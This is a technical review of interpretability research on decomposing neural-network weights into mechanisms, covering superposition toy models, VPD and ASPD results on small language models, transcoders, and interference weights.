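*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the average squared error (L²) to the average fourth power of the error (L⁴). When errors are squared, one error of 1 adds less to the total than ten errors of 0.4 (1 against 1.6). When they are raised to the fourth power, the ten small errors add less (0.26 against 1), so L⁴ discourages a network from ignoring half the functions.

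Under L² loss, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Under L⁴ loss, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's. Every other exponent tested above 2 gave a similar result.

The trained network gives each input a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons that turn on for it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An input's weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity for one input onto another codeword of the same length, the strongest output was always the one for the new codeword. The output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. A network built from just the codewords and three numbers (the weight on the codeword, the weight off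 it and the output scale) has a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

Borobia and colleagues also trained networks with both losses, using twice as many features as neurons. They measured how many features can be present before some feature becomes impossible to detect with any linear reading and threshold. Under L² this limit was close to 1, so detection could already fail with two features present. Under L⁴ it rose from 4.5 with 50 neurons to 10.5 with 400. Random codes reached 3.2 and 8.9, so much of this capacity does not depend on training.

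Nobody has yet shown whether the weights of the L⁴ network split into mechanisms. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test APD and SPD. The linear results suggest that W_in splits exactly into its 100 columns, because it gives each input its own coordinate. They also suggest that at most 50 functions can have exact, freely ablatable pieces in W_out, the same limit as in the original model.

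Whether W_out can be split approximately may depend on how one measures error. The natural pieces are its 100 rows, one per output. Borobia and colleagues found that L⁴ training makes the leverages almost equal, at about 1/2 each for 100 features and 50 neurons. When one feature is present, the squared interference in the other 99 outputs therefore totals at least 1/(1/2) − 1 = 1 times the squared signal. Deleting those 99 rows would change the output by at least as much as the signal in squared error. In fourth powers, the change could be as little as 1% of the signal, because the interference is spread over 99 outputs. The 100 rows might therefore be too inaccurate a split for a decomposition trained with L² error, but accurate enough for one trained with L⁴.

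### Dense solutions to the AND task

Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task that Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. A typical network had 100 inputs, with three active at a time, and used 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. In the trained networks, every neuron had a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25 on every input and contributed to every output, unlike in the sparse hand-built design.

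For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input present, their outputs are:

| Inputs present | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

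Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives the AND. Other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Even with one neuron available for every pair, training spread each AND over all the neurons. With 10 or more inputs present at a time, training began to produce cruder solutions.

The network may have been too small for the sparse design. Hänni and colleagues calculate the connection probability by dividing the squared logarithm of the number of features by the square root of the number of neurons. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.67 here, so the design would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

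Newgas did not run a parameter decomposition on this network. The network's first matrix splits exactly into 100 columns, one per input, but as in the hand-built design, no piece of the matrix is specific to a single AND.

The networks trained with L⁴ loss and on the AND task have only one layer of neurons, so noise from idle circuits can't return in a later layer. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments, one-layer networks connected their circuits sparsely to neurons only after she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. She used L² loss, which she thinks was probably the wrong choice for encouraging superposition. Sparse connections limit how many mechanisms share each weight, so the weights of deeper networks might split more cleanly than those of one-layer networks.

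## What do decompositions of trained language models show?

The most complete test on a trained language model came in April 2026, when Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small transformer. Nobody knows this model's mechanisms in advance, so the decomposition can't be compared with a known answer. Researchers can still check whether the pieces add up to the weights, whether the unneeded pieces can be ablated in any combination, and whether any matrix has more pieces than dimensions.

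### A remainder and an adversary

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one pieces and learned importances, and treats the difference between W and the sum of the pieces as a part of its own:

```
Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ
```

Claim (a) holds by definition when Δ is included. The remaining question is whether the network ever needs Δ, whose importance VPD fixes at zero. Δ can have any rank and could hide a lot of computation, so VPD also penalizes its size.

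VPD also changes how training chooses the ablations. It keeps SPD's random factors, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, but adds an equally weighted test in which an adversary chooses r_c. The adversary calculates how the error changes with each r_c and moves them all in the direction that increases it, keeping each between 0 and 1. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities for the next token are from the original ones.

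Bushnaq and colleagues think a test with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict, because the adversary could exploit interference peculiar to a single input, as in the associative memory with 10,000 random pieces. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore give the adversary only one r_c per piece for a whole batch. During training, the adversary has separate values for each position in the batch, but it carries them over from one batch to the next and updates them only three times per step. In both cases, the weaknesses it can exploit are mostly those that recur across inputs. VPD's test is therefore weaker than condition (c), which applies to every input separately.

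A single transformer predicts all the importances. Its input is the activations entering every matrix at every position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times the number of weights it helps decompose. It can't add anything to the network's computation directly, because its output only sets how far each piece may be ablated.

SPD allowed importances slightly below zero, which could make the factors negative. A smaller change in VPD rules this out. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this change largely removed the spurious splitting that too high an importance penalty had caused in SPD's toy model.

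### Results on a four-layer model

About 28 million of the language model's 67 million parameters are outside the embedding. VPD decomposed 24 matrices, six in each layer. Four of the six belong to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to attend to, and the value and output matrices determine what information to move. The other two belong to the MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. The up matrix computes the inputs to the neurons, which apply a smooth version of the ReLU called the GELU, and the down matrix multiplies their outputs.

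VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use if its average importance is above one millionth.

| Layer | Pieces allowed | In use | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A typical position needs about 2% of the pieces in use, or between eight and nine per matrix.

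Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well these pieces reproduce the model by removing Δ, ablating the other pieces in several ways and measuring the loss on new text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. They also report how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Training compute for the same loss |
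|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If Δ and the unneeded pieces could be ablated without effect, the first four rows would have the same loss. The ablated models generate text that is mostly similar in kind to the original's, and the increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token only from 6.7% to 5.3%. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the pieces marked as needed leave out much of what it learned later.

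The loss also rises as more of the supposedly unneeded pieces are removed. Superposition would produce this pattern if each piece supplied only part of its feature's signal and interference from the other pieces supplied the rest. Missing mechanisms or imprecise pieces would also produce it, and we can't tell from the losses alone which explanation is right.

The adversary does far more damage. On 128 sequences of 512 tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues measured these divergences from the original model:

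| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Ablating supposedly unneeded pieces therefore sometimes makes the model much worse than random guessing, because it becomes confident in wrong tokens.

Interference specific to individual inputs is unlikely to explain all of this failure, since the adversary had to use the same r_c for all 128 sequences. Part of the failure may come from testing rank-one pieces separately. If two of them form a single rank-two mechanism, a fair test would remove both by the same amount, but VPD's adversary can remove one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters. They suspect that substantially more robust decompositions are possible, but they don't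 expect or want complete robustness.

### Fewer pieces than dimensions

Each of the 24 matrices has a smaller dimension of 768, so each has rank at most 768, and their ranks total at most 18,432. Writing a matrix exactly as a sum of rank-one pieces takes at least as many pieces as its rank. Trained matrices usually have full rank, so the 9,972 pieces in use almost certainly don't add up exactly to the weights.

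The part of W missing from the sum of the pieces in use must be in Δ or in the 28,940 unused pieces. Δ is W minus the sum of all the pieces, used and unused, and nothing in VPD's loss directly shrinks an unused piece. So a small Δ would not show that the pieces in use add up to nearly W.

Δ seems to be small. Its average squared entry is 0.0000024, so a typical entry is about 0.0015. Many language models start training with weights of typical size 0.02. If W's entries were still about that large, Δ would be about 8% of the size of W, or 0.6% in squared size. Removing Δ raises the loss by only 0.01, but that cancels the improvement from the last 18% of the training compute.

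VPD had only 512 rank-one pieces for each query and key matrix, so if such a matrix has rank 768, the remainder Δ must have rank at least 256. This limit also means that the run could not have found more pieces than dimensions in these matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues give separate counts for the attention matrices in layer 1. Subtracting these from the layer's total leaves 462 pieces for its two MLP matrices together.

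| Matrix in layer 1 | Inputs | Pieces allowed | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 768 | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 768 | 1,024 | 226 |
| Output | 768 | 1,024 | 97 |
| MLP up and down | 768 and 3,072 | 6,656 | 462 in total |

No matrix in this layer has more than 768 pieces in use. The totals for the other layers don't show whether the same is true of their matrices. Layer 0 has the most pieces in use, with 3,709. It could reach that total without any matrix exceeding 768, because its query and key matrices could have up to 512 each and the other four up to 768 each, for a total of 4,096. But one of its MLP matrices could also have well over 768.

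Such a count would mean different things for different matrices. The up matrix has 768 inputs, and the GELU after it can suppress some interference, so more than 768 pieces would suggest that the GELU had raised the limit above what a linear network allows. The down matrix has 3,072 inputs, so it could have 2,000 freely ablatable pieces even if the network used its output linearly.

Layer 1 may also be a poor guide to the rest of the model. It has by far the fewest pieces in use, and many of the pieces in its up matrix act strongly on the same neurons at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues call its decomposition "somewhat pathological".

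Some of its pieces do have clear roles. An attention score compares the current token's activation x with an earlier token's activation y. In each of the model's six attention heads, which compute their scores separately, the score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

```
score = Σ (v_c·x) (u_c·R u_d) (v_d·y)      over query pieces c and key pieces d
```

Here the u vectors are the parts belonging to that head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use form 720 pairs. One pair interacts strongly when the tokens are close together, and its pieces matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Deleting its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query pieces changed average attention very little. The pair acts across several heads, so describing each head separately would have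 split it up.

### Why so few?

The low count could mean that this model has few mechanisms. A model with four layers may rely on a few hundred broadly useful operations per matrix. Capacity isn't the limit, since by the earlier estimate for random pieces with a threshold on each readout, a 3,072×768 matrix could store about 15,000 associations if the model used only one at a time.

Merging mechanisms into one piece would also lower the count. VPD's frequency penalty discourages merging but may not prevent it. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each piece. It labeled one value piece in layer 1 "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)", which could describe one mechanism or two that share a read vector. It labeled an output piece as having no clear pattern.

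The decomposition could miss rare mechanisms entirely. If the model needs a piece at fewer than one position in a million, the piece's average importance is below the threshold, so it doesn't count as in use. VPD's training covered about 13 billion token positions, so such a piece could have mattered thousands of times. But its effect on the average loss would still be tiny, so its weights could stay in Δ or among the unused pieces.

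Backup mechanisms are harder to detect. If two mechanisms do the same job and either is enough, training the decomposition can keep one and treat the other as unneeded. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* demonstrates this with a toy transformer that learned to copy a number in two separate attention layers. The transformer's training randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each had to learn to do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. The same problem could affect VPD's decomposition, because no term in its loss rewards finding every mechanism.

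### More capacity and different seeds

Giving VPD more pieces did not raise the number in use, which suggests that it was not running out of them. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of pieces. In all four runs, including the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use. Accuracy and the number of pieces needed per position also stayed about the same. When they gave transcoders more features, however, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

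These counts include only pieces that activate at least once per million tokens, which is a different definition from the earlier one. The original decomposition is one of the four runs, so its pieces number 9,972 under one definition and at most 7,000 under the other.

The test makes it unlikely that a shortage of pieces caused the low count. It can't rule out that the method merged or missed mechanisms, because a method that consistently merges pieces would also give a stable count.

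Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether larger decompositions split a piece into several similar ones. They counted two pieces as a match if their write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. For transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features per layer, the figure was 57%. The comparison somewhat overstates VPD's advantage, because many of its pieces have no close match in another run.

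This is clear from the runs with different random seeds. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in another and averaged the cosine similarities:

| What they compared | Trained | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of pieces that act together | 0.32 | Not reported |

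VPD runs with different seeds agree well above chance, but they don't give the same pieces, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, are no more consistent, with scores of 0.35 to 0.44. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations score 0.61 to 0.81.

Grouping the rank-one pieces raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. If the disagreement came mainly from higher-rank mechanisms, which fix only the sum of their rank-one pieces, grouping should have removed most of it. But Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so it may have put the wrong pieces together. They also think the model may have many equally valid decompositions. The pentagon decoder is a small example of how this could happen, because its read vectors can tilt without violating any condition.

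### Decomposing the network for a few inputs

Targeted decomposition, published in July 2026, lets the pieces explain only part of W and leaves the rest in a remainder, Δ. It uses two streams of text. On the first, which contains the inputs of interest, the pieces must reproduce the output while an adversary ablates Δ. On the second, which is ordinary training text, Δ stays on at full strength. The penalty on importances applies to both streams, so training favors leaving in Δ everything that the chosen inputs don't need.

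The parts still add up to W exactly, but Δ's role is the opposite of its role in VPD. It now contains most of the network, and the model needs it to process ordinary text.

Pieces found by separate targeted runs need not be parts of one split of the weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* applies the method to the toy model with five features in two dimensions and an identity matrix in the middle. With one feature as the target, the method found a single piece of the identity, which maps that feature's direction to itself. With three features as the target, it found both dimensions. Running the method separately for each feature would give five pieces that each do their own feature's job, but they could not sum to the identity, because their traces would add up to 5 and the identity's trace is 2.

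On VPD's four-layer language model, the targets were two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 pieces, whereas the full VPD decomposition needs 1,708 for the same inputs. The number is smaller because the two prompts give each matrix at most five different input vectors (each prompt has three tokens, and the first is the same). Five rank-one pieces per matrix, or 120 in total, can therefore reproduce every output exactly, however many mechanisms the model uses. If two mechanisms always receive the same inputs in the same proportions, the target data cannot separate them.

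The pieces agreed well across two random seeds, especially in their read vectors. Sixty-nine of the 77 pieces also had a strong match when the method decomposed the two prompts separately. But consistency is easier with so few inputs.

The method found more pieces for a broader target, code in CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. It found 1,638 pieces across the 24 matrices, an average of 68 per matrix, which is still far below 768. A model made of only these pieces had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. There were also preliminary signs that some backup mechanisms for CSS had ended up in Δ.

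The best evidence that targeted pieces act as separate units comes from editing a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embedding. Swapping the write vectors of two pairs of pieces made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The pieces weren't trained to be interchangeable in this way, so the result adds evidence beyond the loss. But it covers only two memorized phrases, and it could hold even if the rest of W can't be split.

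Christensen and Smith had earlier used SPD on an even narrower target in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their data were two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP layer made the model less likely to name the right sport in one sentence, with little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for golf's most famous athlete.

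SPD trains the pieces to sum to W even when the model uses very little of W on the data. Most of W then has to go into pieces that aren't needed for the two sentences. Christensen and Smith warn that training can write new computation into these pieces and produce a smaller circuit than the model's own. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time, so that the pieces had to work with the original weights. As with the two import prompts, the small number of inputs limits how many pieces are needed, so 96 is not an estimate of how many mechanisms GPT-2 contains.

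Their toy induction model shows more clearly how pieces relate to features. Its second value matrix has to pass on which of 128 tokens the model should copy. SPD used 11 pieces for this instead of one per token, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think the matrix needs several dimensions to keep the tokens apart. Each token is then a combination of shared pieces.

### More pieces than dimensions

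In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested ASPD, which ties each piece to an activation feature, on one matrix in each of three language models. This is the only one of these experiments in which the pieces clearly outnumber the dimensions, partly because the researchers set how many pieces are available.

The ASPD paper compares ASPD with a transcoder and with its own runs of VPD. To score a piece, it gives a language model four examples on which the piece was active and one from a different piece, and asks the model to pick the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.20.

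| Matrix | Inputs | Pieces available | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP up | 768 | 24,576 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP down | 9,216 | 36,864 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 4,096 | 36,864 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

On average, 32 pieces were active at a time. On Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, ASPD had nine times as many pieces available as the matrix has inputs, and a typical piece was active on a recognizable kind of text. Cao and colleagues also deleted from the weights the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random pieces. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, so deleting the selected pieces was no more targeted than deleting random ones.

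VPD's near-chance scores on the larger models raise serious doubts about whether the method scales, but they may partly reflect the setup. Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Bushnaq and colleagues used for a much smaller model, and several of VPD's settings need extensive tuning for each new model. Counting only pieces with importance above 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's scores in Bushnaq and colleagues' test, didn't help on the larger models. Adding ASPD's local error to VPD's loss helped only slightly.

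Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small at once, using 6,144 pieces for each matrix. They looked for a known circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights strongly suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit depends on. Other pieces were coarser than expected. One responded to any token that follows a name, whereas the known mechanism distinguishes between names.

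ASPD's pieces need not add up to W, so its results don't show that these weights split into more mechanisms than dimensions. Qwen's attention output matrix writes directly to the residual stream. To the extent that the model uses this output linearly, at most 4,096 features can have exact pieces that can be freely ablated. If many more than 4,096 of the 36,864 pieces are in use, most of those in use must rely on ASPD's gates, which the original matrix doesn't have.

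## What should count as a mechanism when weights do not split by feature?

When a matrix doesn't split by feature, researchers can accept larger mechanisms or relax the requirements on small ones. ASPD takes the second approach, since its pieces need not add up to the weights. The matrix 5I, which multiplies three features in a plane by 5, is small enough to test the alternatives by hand.

### Keeping the block whole

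APD treats 5I as a single component of rank two. Heimersheim agrees, although he raised the example as a problem for weight linearity. Bushnaq argues for this treatment on the grounds that the best accurate explanation is the one with the shortest description, measured in bits.

Suppose the plane holds 100 million feature directions. The four entries of a 2×2 matrix take 64 bits at 16 bits each. A list with one component per feature would be over a million times as long, even at one bit per component. Identifying the component that an input uses would take another 27 bits, which aren't needed for a block that every input uses.

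The list wouldn't add any information either. Anyone who has the matrix and the feature directions can compute W f_i for every feature.

Judged by description length, the split is sometimes better than the block. A 768×768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and a rank-one piece of it has 1,535 free numbers, so an exact split into 768 pieces takes about twice as many numbers as the matrix. But if a typical input uses only ten pieces, what the matrix does on that input can be described with 15,350 numbers, 2.6% as many as the matrix has. The split loses this advantage if every input uses all 768 pieces.

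VPD is meant to find short descriptions of the weights that each input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a stand-in for their real goal, a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. The bit count is therefore a strong argument against 100 million components in a plane, but a weaker guide in closer cases.

SPD kept the identity matrix in the toy model's hidden layer whole. A commenter in the discussion of SPD objected that a reader may still want to know which features pass through the block, and wanted five rank-one maps for five features, each from a feature's input direction to its output direction. Bushnaq replied that splitting the matrix would be a mistake because it does the same thing to every feature.

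Someone with the block and a dictionary of feature directions can answer the commenter's question. Multiplying each direction by W gives all five input-output pairs. These pairs describe what W does to the features, but they aren't parts of W that one could remove.

The objection is stronger when the block is large. SPD left the output matrix of the compressed-computation model as one component of rank 50, and the commenter complained of learning nothing from it. Explaining such a matrix requires studying the activity patterns that enter it and which parts of its output later layers use.

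### Weight settings that do not add

Bushnaq's weaker condition, which Heimersheim described, requires every ablation in a description to match some setting of the network's weights. For three mechanisms, A, B and C, let θ_ABC be the original weights, and let θ_AB be weights with which the network still performs A and B but not C. The condition requires settings θ_AB, θ_AC, θ_BC, θ_A, θ_B and θ_C. Weight linearity also requires them to add:

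```
θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C
```

A small network can meet the weaker condition without meeting the stronger one. Suppose A and C each send a constant signal of 0.5 into a neuron that outputs ReLU(total − 0.4). The neuron's output adds an unwanted term to B's result, which a bias β cancels.

| Mechanisms kept | Signal from A | Signal from C | Leak | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
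| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Every ablation has a matching setting, but these settings don't add up across features. The values of the bias β for A alone, B alone and C alone sum to −0.2, whereas the full network requires −0.6. Removing A must raise β by 0.5 if C is present but only by 0.1 if C has already been removed, so no fixed part of the weights can belong to A.

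Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, also doubt that mechanisms always add. In their example, a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can point the features in opposite directions and use a single weight of 2. Doubling either feature alone would also take a weight of 2, so the combined weight is the maximum of the two individual weights, not their sum.

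But no value of that weight doubles one feature and removes the other, so the pair also fails the weaker condition and counts as one mechanism. Olah and colleagues accept that this description is tempting here but find it less natural in higher dimensions, where features may only partly share weights.

The weaker condition doesn't help with 5I either. To remove only f_1, we would need a matrix that maps f_1 to zero, f_2 to 5f_2 and f_3 to 5f_3. Since f_1 = −f_2 − f_3, any matrix that does this to f_2 and f_3 also maps f_1 to 5f_1. In any number of dimensions, if a feature lies in the span of the others, no change to W can remove its output and leave theirs unchanged, unless W already maps it to zero. Allowing settings that don't add can help with nonlinear interactions between mechanisms, but not with linear dependence between features.

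Bushnaq called the weaker condition mechanistic faithfulness, but in the VPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues use that term for ablation in any combination. The fake split 5 = 5 + 5 − 5 passes the weaker test because deleting the −5 leaves a weight of 10, which is a possible setting of the network, but it fails VPD's test because the deletion doubles the output.

Any parts that sum to the weights pass the weaker test, since every partial sum is also a possible setting of the weights, so the test is too weak to identify mechanisms on its own. It is also hard to use without additivity. Twenty additive parts determine the weights for all of their roughly one million combinations, but if the settings don't add, some other rule has to generate them.

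### One unit per feature

Transcoders give up the original weights altogether. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time:

```
output ≈ Σ d_i ReLU(e_i·x − b_i)
```

Unit i of a transcoder reads along e_i, has its own threshold b_i, and writes along d_i. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed transcoders for tracing circuits because an interpretable feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing a circuit through all of them quickly becomes unmanageable.

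The same idea works for 5I. Each feature gets a unit that reads along f_i, applies a ReLU without a threshold and writes 5f_i. When only f_1 is present, the other two readings are negative, so the output is exactly 5f_1. Deleting unit 1 removes that output without changing the outputs for f_2 and f_3. No 2×2 matrix can send f_1 to zero and still send f_2 to 5f_2 and f_3 to 5f_3. Without their ReLUs, the three units would add up to 7.5I.

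The replacement isn't exact on other inputs. When f_1 and f_2 are both present, their units each have activation 1/2, so the output is 2.5(f_1 + f_2), half the output of 5I. Since deleting a unit has no exact counterpart in the original weights, an experiment on the transcoder may not predict the effect of any edit to the model.

Cao and colleagues found that approximate edits are possible. They treated the rank-one matrix formed by a transcoder-like unit's read and write vectors as a piece of W, and subtracted the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. In the three language models they tested, this concentrated the change on that feature 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as subtracting random pieces did. But the change in the chosen feature was still at most about 5% of the change in other features. The pieces help identify relevant weights, but subtracting them is far from removing the feature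 cleanly.

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method from the layer's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on varied data found those neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra unit for that exact input, which the original network doesn't have, and its units for the first three positions stopped responding to it. Memorizing the repeated input let the transcoder activate one unit instead of three, which its training rewarded.

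Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. But he doesn't think a perfect match is desirable under superposition. If a feature uses ten neurons that other features also use, the Jacobian includes small contributions from those features too.

Jacobians also give a test for transcoders of real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many units closely match a single neuron of the original layer in both read and write directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these units accounted for 58% to 83% of all unit activations.

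For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was only about 0.3. The neuron-like units alone scored about the same, and all the other units together scored about 0.05. This matters for weight-based methods because neurons already split the down matrix additively. The matrix is exactly the sum of one rank-one matrix per neuron, each holding the column of weights leading out of that neuron. So the part of the transcoder that best matched the layer was the part closest to the original weights.

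Larger transcoders found few additional stable units relative to their increase in size. With 32,000 units, about 9,800 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random seed. With a million units, about 22,000 did. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately. Larger transcoders do use more units, as the comparison with VPD showed, but most of the extra units depend on the random seed.

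The units without a matching neuron may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder unit activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while almost none of the phrases had a single neuron that did so. They aren't sure that the model represents these phrases as separate features. A transcoder can therefore provide a unit for a rare feature, but the unit alone doesn't show that the model has a mechanism for that feature.

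Cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers at once, can also match a model's behavior while misrepresenting its circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a circuit that takes several steps with a sum of one-step circuits.

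Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, tried a compromise between transcoders and whole blocks. They replace an MLP layer with matrices U_t V_t that switch on only for some inputs:

```
output ≈ Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x
```

Here φ is the function that switches each block on or off. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from blocks with ranks between 32 and 512. With the same number of active units, even the smallest mixtures reproduced the layer more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In another model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched the original layer's better than the transcoders' did.

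Lindsey and colleagues were partly reacting to how transcoders handle addition. They had seen a separate unit for each fact like "6 + 9 ends in 5", although other research suggests that language models add numbers with simple geometric transformations. A block can apply one such transformation to many numbers, so it needs far fewer units.

A block still doesn't show which features pass through it. Lindsey and colleagues tried to find out by listing the pairs of input and output features that each block connects most strongly, but they found the lists hard to interpret and suspected that interference was the cause.

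### Weights between features

The strength of such a connection is called a virtual weight. If W reads features f_i, and something later reads its output along g_j, the virtual weight from i to j is g_j·(W f_i). For 5I, with later units reading along the same three arrows, the virtual weights are

```
             from f_1   from f_2   from f_3
to f_1           5        -2.5       -2.5
to f_2         -2.5         5        -2.5
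to f_3         -2.5       -2.5         5
```

The table has five more entries than the matrix, which has only four. If a ReLU follows, the table's six negative entries have no effect when only one feature is present. Removing them leaves 5 times the 3×3 identity matrix, which has rank three, so no 2×2 matrix can produce it. One can sort virtual weights into useful connections and interference, but the table without the interference usually doesn't correspond to any setting of W.

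Olah and colleagues studied this sorting problem in toy models in 2025 and considered two definitions of interference weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between each virtual weight and the weight an ideal network without superposition would have. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if deleting it on its own doesn't raise the loss.

In a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar across two training runs, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a harder model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small ones wouldn't separate the two kinds. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later ranked the virtual weights of a model closely based on the harder one. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the interference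 was harmful.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic did the same kind of analysis on a trained transformer with one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term that kept the output exact. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

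Some virtual weights are clearly interference. The largest one from the token "IN" to the output predicts "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The path goes directly from one token to another, so the example doesn't depend on the transcoder.

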